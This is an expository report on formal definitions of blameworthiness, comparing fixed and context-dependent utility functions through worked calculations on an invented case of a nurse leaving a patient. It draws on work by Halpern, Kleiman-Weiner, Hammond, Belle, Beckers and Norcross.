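# Fixed and Context-Dependent Utility Functions in Judging Blame

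## What a utility function is, and how circumstances can enter it

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome of a choice, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to work out which choice makes sense when the outcome is uncertain. Some computer scientists now also use them to judge blame. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines how much blame an act deserves using a utility function and the probabilities of what might happen. Anyone who applies this definition has to assign utilities to outcomes, and so has to decide fairly early whether an outcome keeps the same number in every situation or whether the number may change with the circumstances in which the person acted.

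In an invented case, a nurse is on evening duty with a patient who is unsteady on his feet. She leaves her post before the shift ends and goes home, and the patient may get up and fall. One evening she leaves only because she wants to be at home, and another evening she leaves because her child is hurt. Her action and the danger to the patient are the same both times, but few people would blame her equally for the two.

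### Outcomes, acts and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* divides a decision into acts, outcomes and states. An act is something the person can do, such as leaving the ward or staying. An outcome is something she cares about for its own sake. In a judgement of blame, the outcome (O) consists of the features of what happens that receive a value, such as whether the patient falls and whether the nurse is at home. States are things outside her control that influence how the decision turns out. This report uses "context" (X) in a related sense, for the circumstances in which she acts, which are fixed before the act and not caused by it. The context includes the child's injury, the patient's condition and the number of colleagues on the ward, and she need not know all of it.

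Probability is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely an outcome is if she performs a given act. The expected utility of an act is then the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the act) × (utility of the outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it at home gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it is better to take it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it gives 4, so it is better to leave it.

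So a ranking of outcomes is not enough, because the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter too. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no comparison between acts. In the nurse's case, one needs to know how much better being at home is than being at work, and how bad a fall is, on a common scale.

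Utility also need not be selfish. Bentham and the other classical utilitarians used the word to mean pleasure or happiness, but most decision theorists today use it as a measure of preference, and a person can prefer to die rather than let his child die. The philosopher John Broome takes utility to measure what is objectively better, regardless of what anyone prefers. The mathematics works with either reading, but the difference matters a lot for blame, because the nurse's own preferences and a considered view of what matters more may give quite different numbers for the same evening at home.

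### The same outcome with one value or with several

A fixed utility function, written U(O), takes only the outcome as its input. If "the nurse is at home and the patient has not fallen" has a certain utility on the first evening, it has the same utility on the second. A context-dependent utility function, written U(O;X), takes both the outcome and the context, so the same outcome can have a higher utility on the evening when the child is hurt.

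A context can change how likely an outcome is, and it can also change how good or bad the outcome is. Only the second effect requires U(O;X). Even with a fixed function, the expected utility of leaving varies from evening to evening, because the chance of a fall varies.

The idea that circumstances affect value is old. Daniel Bernoulli, writing in 1738, imagined a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. On average the ticket pays 10,000, which is more than it costs, and the odds are the same for every buyer. Yet it is sensible for a rich man to buy it and foolish for a pauper. Bernoulli concluded that the same prize must be worth different amounts to the two men. If the outcome is the prize, the buyer's wealth is a context that changes its value. (One could instead count the buyer's total wealth as the outcome and keep a fixed function,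 a manoeuvre with complications of its own.)

Decision theorists usually speak of state-independent and state-dependent utility. Leonard Savage's theory, a standard foundation for the subject, relies on what the textbook chapter *State independence* calls constant outcomes, which have the same value to the decision-maker whatever the state of the world. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-Dependent Utilities* that somebody has to choose which outcomes to treat as constant, that several choices are often possible, and that each can lead to different probabilities and utilities. Suppose an observer notices that the nurse goes home more readily on some evenings than on others. Home may be worth more to her on those evenings, or she may think a fall less likely. Her choices alone may not reveal which explanation is right.

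In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern published a definition of degree of blame that used probabilities but not utilities. The question of how circumstances can enter a utility function arose in the study of blame in 2018, when Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner added utilities to handle cases like Bob's. Bob can save Tom only by giving up his own life. He does nothing, and Tom dies. Bob's choice determined whether Tom lived, but we don't usually blame him, since saving Tom would have required such a great sacrifice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's utility function applies to whole "worlds", which are complete settings of the variables inside the model, and a modeller using it doesn't have to separate outcome from circumstance.

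*Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) introduced the separation. It describes a system that learns models of moral decisions from data and uses them to compute Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blame scores. A user can give the system a utility function or have it learn one from recorded choices. If the function is learned, the user must also choose between U(O) and U(O;X), which is where the notation comes from. Hammond and Belle offer this choice because how good an outcome is sometimes depends on the context.

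### Causing a harm, acting wrongly and deserving blame

In ordinary speech, "to blame" can mean little more than "the cause". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the examples of a hurricane to blame for a wrecked harbour and a cat to blame for a broken vase. Nobody should resent the hurricane. If the patient falls, the nurse's absence may be among the causes on both evenings, along with a wet floor.

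Whether she acted *wrongly* is a separate question, about whether she ought not to have done what she did in those circumstances. Whether she *deserves blame* is another. To answer it, most philosophers would want to know whether she could reflect and decide, whether she controlled what she did, and whether she knew what might follow or was at fault for not knowing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* similarly distinguishes responsibility from culpability. A person is responsible for an act if others can reasonably expect her to answer for it, even if she has a perfectly good answer, and culpable if she is at fault.

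In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formal definitions, causation depends on what actually happened, while blameworthiness depends on what it was reasonable to expect before the act. Someone can therefore cause an outcome without being blameworthy for it, as in their version of a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith. If he had not, a third man, Black, would have tried to persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones's poison is a cause of the death. But if the probability that Black would have tried and succeeded is 1, Smith was going to die whatever Jones did, so Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is zero, even though he meant to kill Smith.

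Many readers will object to that, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it reasonable and add that such certainty is rare in real life. Their number measures blame for one *outcome*, and they treat intention separately. They also admit that their "blameworthy" is close to what other people call "responsible". A high score therefore doesn't prove that an act was wrong. In the trolley problem, somebody diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one. Their definition makes the person who diverts it fully blameworthy for the one death, though most people think the choice is reasonable.

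Nor does a low score prove that it was right, because there are two quite different ways to answer an accusation. A *justification* is a claim that the act was not wrong in the circumstances. An *excuse* concedes that the act was wrong and denies that the person deserves blame for it, or full blame. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also speaks of *exemption*, for those who lack the capacities that blame presupposes.)

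Aristotle's examples, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells them, include both justifications and excuses, though he did not sort them this way. Sailors in a storm throw their cargo overboard to save the ship. Aristotle thought this act was not fully voluntary, but it is natural to call it justified, since it was the right thing to do. Oedipus killed an old man without knowing that the man was his father, and his ignorance is at best an excuse for killing his father. Aristotle also thought that some pleas fail altogether, and that no threat, for example, could compel a man to kill his mother.

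The child's injury could lessen the nurse's blame in either way. Perhaps a parent ought to go to an injured child, so she did nothing wrong, or perhaps she ought to have stayed, but we forgive her because hardly anyone would have managed it. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, a costly alternative lowers the blame in both cases, so we can't tell from the resulting number which one applies.

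### Four ways in which circumstances change the verdict

*The probability of harm.* Suppose that on one evening the patient is still groggy from an anaesthetic, and on another a second nurse is sitting within sight of his bed. Leaving is much more dangerous on the first evening, but the utility function is the same on both because a fall would be equally bad. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count only the difference an act makes to the outcome in question. In one of their examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. If someone pulls it, five will still die, and the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. A person who does nothing bears some blame for the sixth death but none for the other five.

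*The options open to her.* Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the act with each alternative the person had, and the blame score is the highest that any comparison yields. If one phone call would have brought a colleague to the bedside, the nurse could have gone to her child without leaving the patient alone, so the child's injury reduces her blame very little if she never made the call. If nobody could have come, her only alternative was to stay. What counts as an option is partly up to the judge. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner observe that when someone acts with a gun to his head, one modeller may list only the act the gunman demands, which leaves him no choice, while another may also list refusing and dying. They make this point about intention, but it also applies to blame, because the score is zero when there is no alternative to compare the act with.

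*What the judge knows.* A ward manager who hears only that the nurse left may judge her harshly. If the manager then learns that the patient's chart described him as steady on his feet, the manager has reason to use a lower probability of a fall. But the probabilities need not always come from the nurse's own beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention a driver who has had several beers and feels sure he will not hit anyone, and a doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings. For the doctor, they would use the probabilities he should have had. If the chart did carry a warning and the nurse never looked at it, she is in much the same position as the doctor. Hammond and Belle also let a user replace the probabilities of the different contexts, so a judge who later learns which evening it was can update the calculation.

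News about the context does not always change the score, though. Suppose the manager learns that the child was hurt. The injury does not make the patient steadier or bring a colleague to the ward. If the manager uses a fixed utility function, and the outcome includes only the fall and whether the nurse is at home, the score stays the same.

*The value of the outcomes.* Only this last possibility requires U(O;X). Suppose the patient is equally unsteady on both evenings, there is no colleague to call, and the judge knows everything. On the first evening, staying means the nurse loses a few hours at home. On the second, it keeps her from an injured child who needs her. A judge with a fixed function must give "at home" the same utility both times, and therefore assign the same blame, provided that the judge gives cost the same weight on both evenings and does not include the child's injury in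 the outcome itself. A judge with a context-dependent function can give "at home" a higher utility on the second evening. The cost of staying is then higher, so the nurse deserves less blame for leaving.

But people can use the same freedom for worse reasons. Someone could equally say that being at home is worth a great deal to the nurse on the evening of a cup final. The notation U(O;X) allows this, so somebody has to decide which circumstances may raise the utility, and by how much.

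## Calculating blame for the same act in different circumstances

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an act with an alternative by asking how much less likely the alternative would have made the bad outcome and how much more it would have cost the person. Utility affects the blame score only through this cost, so replacing a fixed utility function with a context-dependent one can change the score only by changing how costly the alternatives are.

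### The formula step by step

Call the act a, one alternative a′, and the bad outcome φ. The calculation starts with the difference made:

δ = max(0, probability of φ if she does a − probability of φ if she does a′)

If φ would have been at least as likely under a′, δ is zero and the comparison with a′ brings no blame. The probabilities describe what would happen if she did either act, and records can mislead about that. Suppose nurses on this ward leave early mostly when their patients are asleep. Few falls will follow early departures, but that doesn't make it safe to leave a patient who is awake. Hammond and Belle handle this by calculating the probability of the outcome separately in each context and then averaging over the contexts. The method works if the context includes whatever led the nurse to leave.

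To calculate the cost, c, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have the modeller choose "action-cost variables", which describe what an act demands of the person, such as effort, danger or emotional upheaval. Their utility function applies to whole worlds, so it doesn't give a separate utility for an hour's effort. Instead, they take the world as it is, change only the action-cost variables to the values they would have if the person did a′, and calculate how much utility is lost. The cost c(a′) is the average loss over all possible situations, and c(a) is calculated in the same way. Changing the variables must never make the world better, and leaving one out must never increase an act's cost. Otherwise, the choice of variables is largely up to the modeller.

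The two costs then go into the mitigation factor:

(N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

If a′ costs no more than a, the factor is 1 and there is no mitigation. The more a′ would have cost over and above a, the smaller the factor. N is the cost weight, which can be any number larger than the cost of the costliest act, and the larger it is, the less cost excuses. The blame for doing a instead of a′ is the product of the two parts:

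δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

The degree of blameworthiness for φ is the highest value of this product for any alternative a′.

Bob can save Tom only by dying himself. Tom certainly dies if Bob does nothing and certainly lives if Bob sacrifices himself, so δ is 1. Suppose that doing nothing has a cost of 0 and dying has a cost of 0.9. With N = 1, the mitigation factor and Bob's blame are both 0.1. With N = 10, his blame is 0.91, nearly as much as if he could have saved Tom by shouting a warning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the size of the reduction is "somewhat subjective", and they expect N to depend on the situation. But because N must be larger than the cost of dying, the model can only approximate the judgment that Bob deserves no blame.

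An *act* that is hard on the agent doesn't raise the score either. If the nurse has to walk five miles through snow to get home, leaving may be harder on her than staying would have been. The factor is then 1, so her blame is δ.

The formula also doesn't account for how bad φ is. Suppose leaving raises the chance of a bruise by 0.4 on one evening and the chance of a death by 0.4 on another, and staying costs the same both times. The two scores are equal, so the judge has to remember which is for a bruise and which is for a death. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, drop the utility function and treat the costs as given, and the formula works just as before. They add that it works with anybody's beliefs and anybody's costs, so whoever applies it has to say whose they are using.

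N is in the same units as cost, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes blame scores unless N is multiplied by it too. If Bob's utilities are all ten times larger, the cost of dying is 9, and N = 1 would give him a meaningless blame score of −8. With N = 10, his score is 0.1 again. Adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change blame scores, because cost is a difference between utilities. We therefore can't interpret N = 1 without knowing the scale of the utilities. Hammond and Belle keep theirs between 0 and 1.

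### The nurse on two evenings

Suppose that, for now, the nurse can only leave or stay, and that the patient falls with probability 0.5 if she leaves and 0.1 if she stays, so δ is 0.4. The only action-cost variable is whether she gets home. She did go home, so leaving costs 0, and staying costs whatever being at home is worth to her. Say that value is 0.1 on an ordinary evening, and that a judge who lets it depend on the context sets it at 0.6 when her child is hurt. N is 1.

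| Evening and utility function | δ | Cost of staying | Mitigation factor | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening, either function | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Child hurt, fixed utility | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Child hurt, context-dependent utility | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

With these numbers, the context-dependent function cuts her blame by more than half. Each 0.1 increase in the value of being at home lowers the score by 0.04.

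Blame can also change under a fixed function if the danger changes. If a second nurse is sitting within sight of the bed, the patient falls with probability 0.2 when the first nurse leaves. Then δ is 0.1 and the first nurse's blame is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. That is lower than the 0.16 she gets for leaving an unguarded patient to go to her injured child, even though the fixed function leaves every value unchanged. If the child is hurt *and* the second nurse is there, a context-dependent function gives 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The two effects multiply, and the final number doesn't show how much of the reduction is due to each.

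A judge with a fixed utility function can still reach 0.16 by changing N, the cost weight. If being at home is worth 0.1 and N is 1/6, the mitigation factor is 0.4, the same as when being at home is worth 0.6 and N is 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation, so their definition allows this. A check that a blame model treats people equally should therefore cover N as well as the utility function, because a modeller can give an evening at home the same value in every case and still use N to account for the child's injury.

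### Adding an option

The nurse could also have called a colleague before she left. Suppose the call takes a little time and trouble, with a cost of 0.05, and the patient then falls with probability 0.2. Leaving without calling raises that probability by 0.3, so the blame for not calling is 0.3 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.285.

On the ordinary evening this changes nothing, because the comparison with staying already gives 0.36 and the formula takes the highest result. When the child is hurt, the comparison with staying gives only 0.16, so her blame rises to 0.285. No values have changed. Her blame would still be 0.285 if a worse injury raised the cost of staying from 0.6 to 0.9, because the call would be just as easy.

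When calling is one of her options, a smaller N no longer has the same effect as a context-dependent utility function. Lowering N to 1/6 also makes the trouble of calling a stronger excuse, so the blame for not calling falls from 0.285 to 0.21. It is hard to see why that trouble should excuse her more when her child is hurt. This is a good reason to put the injury into the utility function, where it can raise the value of being at home without changing how much trouble the call is.

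As long as N stays the same, adding options can only raise blame or leave it unchanged, so the nurse's defender will want a shorter list than her accuser will. Adding an option can also raise blame by increasing N, which must exceed the highest cost. If the version with two options gains a ridiculous third, in which the nurse hires a private replacement at a ruinous price, with a cost of 5, the modeller might raise N to 6. The blame for leaving the ward when the child is hurt then jumps from 0.16 to 0.4 × (6 − 0.6)/6 = 0.36. Nobody thinks she should have hired the replacement, and the comparison with that option yields only 0.07, so the increase comes entirely from the larger N. The rule for choosing N exists to keep scores from going negative, but it isn't needed here because the comparison with staying is positive and only the highest comparison counts. A sensible modeller would ignore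 the ridiculous option and leave N at 1.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an act with every alternative when judging blame, but for praise they compare it mainly with a default action, typically doing nothing. They make this restriction because the blame formula gives odd results for praise. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, the formula would make Bob fully answerable for Tom's survival because he could have shot Tom, and it would be odd to praise him for that. Similarly, if the default for the nurse is to finish her shift, she earns no praise for finishing it.

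Some options are open only to people acting together. In an example from Friedenberg and Halpern, a hundred fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish anyway. His own restraint would make almost no difference, so his blame is close to zero, even though the fishermen together have clearly ruined the lake. Friedenberg and Halpern apply the same formula to the group, and count the cost of coordinating as part of the cost of the group's alternatives. The group therefore deserves a lot of blame if the fishermen could easily have coordinated, but little if no two of them speak the same language, which makes coordination extremely costly. Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, a standard game-theory rule for sharing out a total.

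### Two notions of cost

So far, cost has meant what the alternative would have demanded of the nurse. Hammond and Belle measure it differently. They define the cost of an act as its expected utility with a minus sign in front, counting *all* the outcomes in the model:

c(a) = − sum over all outcomes and contexts of U(O;X) × (probability of O, given a and X) × (probability of X)

With a fixed function, U(O) replaces U(O;X). The cost now also includes the patient's safety, so the judge must give it a value. Suppose the patient being unharmed is worth 0.4, and being at home is still worth 0.1 on the ordinary evening and 0.6 when the child is hurt. The best possible outcome on the emergency evening is then worth 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.

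| Evening | Expected utility of leaving | Expected utility of staying | Extra cost of staying | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Child hurt | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.224 |

Both scores are higher than before. Staying makes the patient safer, and the value of that, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, is subtracted from the cost of staying. On the ordinary evening, 0.16 is more than the evening at home is worth, so staying has no extra cost and the nurse gets no mitigation. On the other evening, the cost drops from 0.6 to 0.44. The danger to the patient therefore enters the score twice, in δ and in the cost. A fixed function, in which being at home is always worth 0.1, would give 0.40 on both evenings.

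Hammond and Belle write that their cost is equivalent to the original one for working out blame. That is true if every outcome counts as an action-cost variable, which their restatement of the original definition allows, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's conditions don't allow it here. Suppose the nurse leaves and the patient falls, but he would have been fine if she had stayed. Changing "the patient falls" to the value it would have had if she had stayed makes the world better, and such a change to an action-cost variable must never do that. So the patient's safety can't be part of the cost in the original definition. Readers of a blame score need to know which notion of cost was used. The rule for N also differs, since Hammond and Belle want N to be larger than the highest expected utility of any act, which is 0.8 when the child is hurt.

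Which definition is better depends on what the judge wants the score to measure. In the trolley problem, the original definition makes the person who diverts the trolley fully blameworthy for the one death, because leaving the lever alone would have been no burden to her. Suppose instead that we count all outcomes, let each of the six lives be worth 1/6, and set N at 1. Diverting the trolley has an expected utility of 5/6 and doing nothing has 1/6. Because the expected utility of doing nothing is 2/3 lower, her blame falls to 1/3, which fits better with the common view that diverting the trolley is reasonable. Counting all outcomes makes the score partly reflect the justification for an act, whereas the original definition measures only the burden on the person. That burden is closer to what we usually mean when we say that acting differently would have been a lot to ask.

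The formula can assign blame to someone for choosing the act with the higher expected utility, even when the utility function takes everything into account. When the nurse's child is hurt, leaving has more than twice the expected utility of staying, but the nurse's blame for the fall is still 0.224.

### When it is unclear which evening it was

A ward manager may know that the nurse left but not why. Suppose he thinks the two evenings equally likely and uses Hammond and Belle's cost, which averages over contexts. Leaving has an expected utility of 0.55, the average of 0.30 and 0.80, and staying has 0.36 as before. The extra cost of staying is 0.19, so blame is 0.4 × (1 − 0.19) = 0.324.

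This score is higher than the average of the two separate scores, (0.40 + 0.224)/2 = 0.312, because a negative extra cost counts as zero. On the ordinary evening, staying is better than leaving by 0.06, so the extra cost is −0.06. If the manager scores each evening separately, that cost counts as zero and the average extra cost is 0.22. If he averages the costs first, the −0.06 offsets part of the 0.44 from the other evening, and the average is 0.19, which gives less mitigation.

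This doesn't always happen. If cost means only the burden on the nurse, staying costs 0.1 on one evening and 0.6 on the other, neither is negative, and both methods give 0.26. If phoning a colleague is also an option, the methods differ again, this time in the other direction. Scored separately, the evenings come to 0.36 and 0.285, with an average of 0.3225. If the manager averages the costs first, comparing with staying gives 0.26 and comparing with phoning gives 0.285, so the score is 0.285. The average of the separate scores is higher because each can use whichever alternative gives the nurse more blame that evening, while the single calculation has to use the same one for both.

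The right answer depends on who was uncertain. If the nurse had only a garbled message from the babysitter and thought there was an even chance that her child was hurt, averaging inside the formula describes the choice she faced. But if she knew which evening it was and only the manager doesn't, averaging inside the formula treats her as uncertain when she wasn't. The manager would then do better to score each evening separately and use the average score as his best estimate.

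### Leaving utility out

In the calculations above, the child's injury affects blame by changing the value of an outcome. Other accounts represent the circumstances through something other than an outcome's value, and some have no way to represent the injury.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines blame in terms of degree of responsibility. If an outcome depends directly on what someone did, her responsibility is 1. If k other things would have to be different before the outcome depended on her, her responsibility is 1/(k + 1). If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each voter on the winning side has responsibility 1. If he wins 11–0, five other people would have to change their votes before any one vote mattered, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. A person's blame is her average responsibility across the situations she thought possible before she acted, weighted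 by probability.

In one example, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle, and Billy may be throwing one too. She considers four situations equally likely. If the bottle is already broken, her responsibility is 0. If Billy's rock hits at the same moment as hers, her responsibility is 1/2. If her rock hits first, or if Billy does not throw, it is 1. Her degree of blame is the average over the four situations, 5/8.

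Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that the nurse's patient will fall only if she leaves, a 0.1 chance that he will fall whatever she does, and a 0.5 chance that he won't fall at all. If leaving plays no part in the falls that would have happened anyway, her degree of blame is 0.4. It is the same on both evenings because the child's injury doesn't change these probabilities. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions. They write that Truman was partly to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that we can't tell whether the act was morally reprehensible without considering what else he could have done and what would have followed.

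Beckers's *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) also defines responsibility without utility. Someone is responsible for an outcome if her act caused it and she believed she could have made it less likely by acting differently. Beckers adds a second way to be responsible, to cover cases like a firing squad in which each member is sure that the others will shoot. No single shot changes the probability of the death, so every δ is zero, and Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody would be responsible. If two acts leave the outcome equally likely, he holds a person responsible when she picks the one that is more likely to *cause* it.

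Beckers defines the degree of responsibility as the difference in the outcome's probability plus a weighted share of any extra probability of causing it. He remarks that the first part, when positive, is the same as the 2018 degree of blameworthiness, but this is true only if we ignore cost. Cost matters in the case of the nurse who could have called a colleague. Beckers compares her act on both evenings with staying, the option that makes a fall least likely. On the evening her child is hurt, the 2018 definition compares it with the phone call instead, because staying is then too costly to count for much. Beckers treats responsibility as prior to blame, and he leaves the costs to the person, and how good or bad the outcome was, to a later theory of blame. His account therefore leaves open whether utility should be fixed or context-dependent.

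### Moving the point of comparison

A judge can also keep the utilities fixed and let circumstances change the standard she compares them with. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) do this for harm in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. An event harms someone only if it leaves him worse off than he might have been and his utility is below a default level. They think this default generally depends on the context, though they use a single value in all of their examples. Suppose a bruised patient has a utility of 0.8. On an ordinary ward the default might be 0.9, so a fall that leaves a bruise is a harm. On a ward where people are learning to walk again, everyone expects a few bruises and the default might be 0.7, so the same bruise isn't a harm.

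Letting the default vary with context would not affect blame in the same way as context-dependent utility, though the two look similar. Cost is the difference in utility between two outcomes in the same context, so measuring both from a lower default leaves it unchanged. To excuse the nurse, her child's injury has to widen the gap in utility between being at home and being at work, and a default that shifts equally for both outcomes can't do that.

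Using a default utility is controversial even for judging harm. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) includes a case of a drowning soldier in which an act causes someone's utility to be below the default but, intuitively, doesn't harm him. The paper proposes using a default *action* instead, so the judge asks what would have happened if the person who acted had taken the default action.

In *Utility, Determinism, and Possibility*, Norcross (2008) claims that no single rule can determine the right comparison. On his view, an act harms someone if it leaves that person worse off than the "appropriate alternative" would have, and which alternative is appropriate depends on the conversation in which we discuss the act. In one of his examples, a father writes a will that leaves half his estate to his son. Without a will the son would have inherited everything, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing.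 People can truly say that the will harmed him if they are discussing his plans for the whole estate, or that it benefited him if they are discussing what he deserves, even though the father's act and the son's money are the same in both conversations.

Norcross allows this for praise, blame and talk of responsibility too. If the nurse's colleagues have been talking about how easy it is to get cover, they will compare her leaving with phoning for cover. If they have been talking about nurses who leave early for no reason, her trip to an injured child may seem fairly good. But mentioning an option isn't enough to make it appropriate. Norcross imagines a comic-book fan called Ben, who gets stuck in traffic on the way to help his grandmother after a fall. His friends have spent hours imagining that he has Spider-Man's powers, and they tell him he has harmed her by not swinging from building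 to building. They are wrong, because he can't do that. Norcross expects that in most conversations, difficulty, risk and self-sacrifice will affect the standard for acting rightly. So the things that count as cost in the 2018 formula matter to him as well, but they help decide which option we compare the act with, rather than reducing the blame after the comparison.

A critic, Ben Eggleston, would rather fix the comparison by asking what would have happened if the person had done nothing or had not been there. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies with a case in which someone can press one of a hundred buttons. Button 0 causes a victim no pain, button 99 causes terrible pain, and pressing nothing causes slightly more. If she presses 99, she has benefited her victim compared with doing nothing, which is absurd. And if a kinder person would have taken her place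 and pressed 0, the two comparisons give opposite answers. The nurse's case has the same difficulty, because if she had not come to work that evening, the hospital might have sent someone who stayed.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong raises a different worry, that reasonable people can disagree about which alternative is appropriate. Suppose someone saves seven people from a burning building and could have saved ten, at growing risk to herself. Two speakers agree about every fact and value, but one calls her act good, since rescuing all ten was too much to expect, and the other calls it bad. Norcross compares them to two people who disagree about whether a basketball player is tall because they have different standards in mind. Each may be saying something true by his own standard, and Norcross sees no special problem in that.

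This is a fair account of how people talk, but it doesn't help two ward managers who must agree on what to do about the nurse. Say her child was hurt, and one manager compares her leaving with staying while the other compares it with calling a colleague. Using the 2018 formula, the first calculates her blame as 0.16 and the second as 0.285. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner settle the matter by always using the comparison that gives her the most blame. Norcross has no such rule, but he thinks some standards are better to adopt than others. For him, an act is better or worse only because of its consequences, and blame is a practice we can judge by the good it does. On that view, the managers should ask which comparison would do more good if the ward adopted it, rather than which one is correct.

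## Deciding what counts as part of the outcome

A judge who wants an injured child to lower the nurse's blame does not need a context-dependent utility function. The judge can keep a fixed function and count the child's injury as part of the outcome. Redescription here means moving a feature of the context into the outcome in this way. It always works, so U(O) and U(O;X) may be two ways of writing the same thing.

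### Turning one function into the other

Take any context-dependent function U(O;X). Define a richer outcome, the pair (O,X), which records both what happened and the circumstances in which it happened. Then define a new function V:

V(O,X) = U(O;X)

V takes only the richer outcome as input and always gives the same outcome the same number, so it is a fixed utility function. The context is in place before the nurse acts, so nothing she does changes its probability. The expected utility of an act under V is therefore the same sum over outcomes and contexts that Hammond and Belle use for a context-dependent function. Since expected utilities stay the same, so does the cost of each alternative. The difference made, δ, contains no utilities, so the blame score also stays the same if the cost weight N does.

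The pair (O,X) records the child's injury without explaining what it has to do with being at home. A more natural redescription adds the outcome "child comforted":

U = 0.1 × (at home) + 0.5 × (child comforted)

Each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 if it is false. On the ordinary evening the child needs no comforting, so the nurse gives up 0.1 by staying and her blame is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. On the other evening she gets home and comforts her child only if she leaves, so she gives up 0.6 by staying and her blame is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The context-dependent function gave the same scores, but now every value is the same on both evenings.

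Some additions to the outcome do not change the blame score. Suppose the judge adds "child hurt" to the outcome and gives it a utility of −0.5. The child is hurt whether the nurse leaves or stays, so the −0.5 appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, and her blame is 0.36 again. The injury lowers the score only if it changes how much depends on her choice.

For the same reason, the score doesn't show whether the injury has made being at home better or being at work worse. One judge may value being at home that evening at 0.6 and being at work at 0. Another may value being at home at 0.1, as always, but being at work while her child is hurt at −0.5. The gap is 0.6 for both judges, so both arrive at a score of 0.16.

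### What the model has to contain

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's models, factors outside the model set the values of the *exogenous* variables, and equations inside the model determine the values of the *endogenous* ones. In their trolley model, an exogenous variable determines whether the person pulls the lever, and the equations determine who dies. They assign utilities to worlds described only by the endogenous variables.

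A background circumstance affects the utilities only if the modeller represents it inside the model. If the child's injury is purely exogenous, the world where the nurse leaves and gets home and the patient falls is the same on both evenings and must have the same utility, though the injury could still affect the probabilities.

One of two easy repairs is to add an endogenous variable for whether the child is hurt, and make the gap between home and work larger in worlds where she is. The other is to add a "child comforted" variable, which must also go on the list of action-cost variables because the original definition counts only losses on those. If the list contains only "at home", the cost of staying is 0.1 and the nurse's blame goes back up to 0.36, however much utility the function assigns to comfort. Anyone checking a model therefore needs to see the list of variables, because they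 can't tell whether the injury counted just from knowing that the utility function was fixed.

The distinction between U(O) and U(O;X) has no mathematical content if anything can count as part of the outcome. Most people who have thought hard about rational choice want to restrict what can count.

### Savage's consequences

Savage's theory derives a person's probabilities and utilities from her preferences. Two of his axioms help ensure that outcomes, which he calls consequences, keep their value from one state of the world to another. One requires that if she prefers one consequence to another, she still prefers it given any event she thinks possible. The nurse satisfies this axiom because she would rather be at home than at work on both evenings.

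Under the other axiom, if the nurse would rather bet on one event than another, changing the prize should not change her preference, because her choice is supposed to show which event she thinks is more likely. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that her child will be hurt tonight. She can choose an arrangement that lets her go home only if the child is hurt, or one that lets her go home only if the child is fine. These are worth 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to her, so she picks the first. But if the prize were £50, and £50 were worth the same to her either way, she would bet on the child being fine. Together the two choices violate the axiom, even though both are reasonable, because "at home" isn't a suitable consequence when its value to her depends on whether the child is hurt.

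The standard remedy is to describe the outcome in more detail. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, cites Savage's requirement that the description of a state leave out no relevant aspect, and interprets this as a way to include every feature of the consequences that the decision-maker cares about. If someone deciding whether to go to an Italian restaurant cares about tiramisu, her description should include whether the restaurant serves it. Similarly, the nurse should split "at home" into "at home comforting a hurt child" and "at home with nothing wrong".

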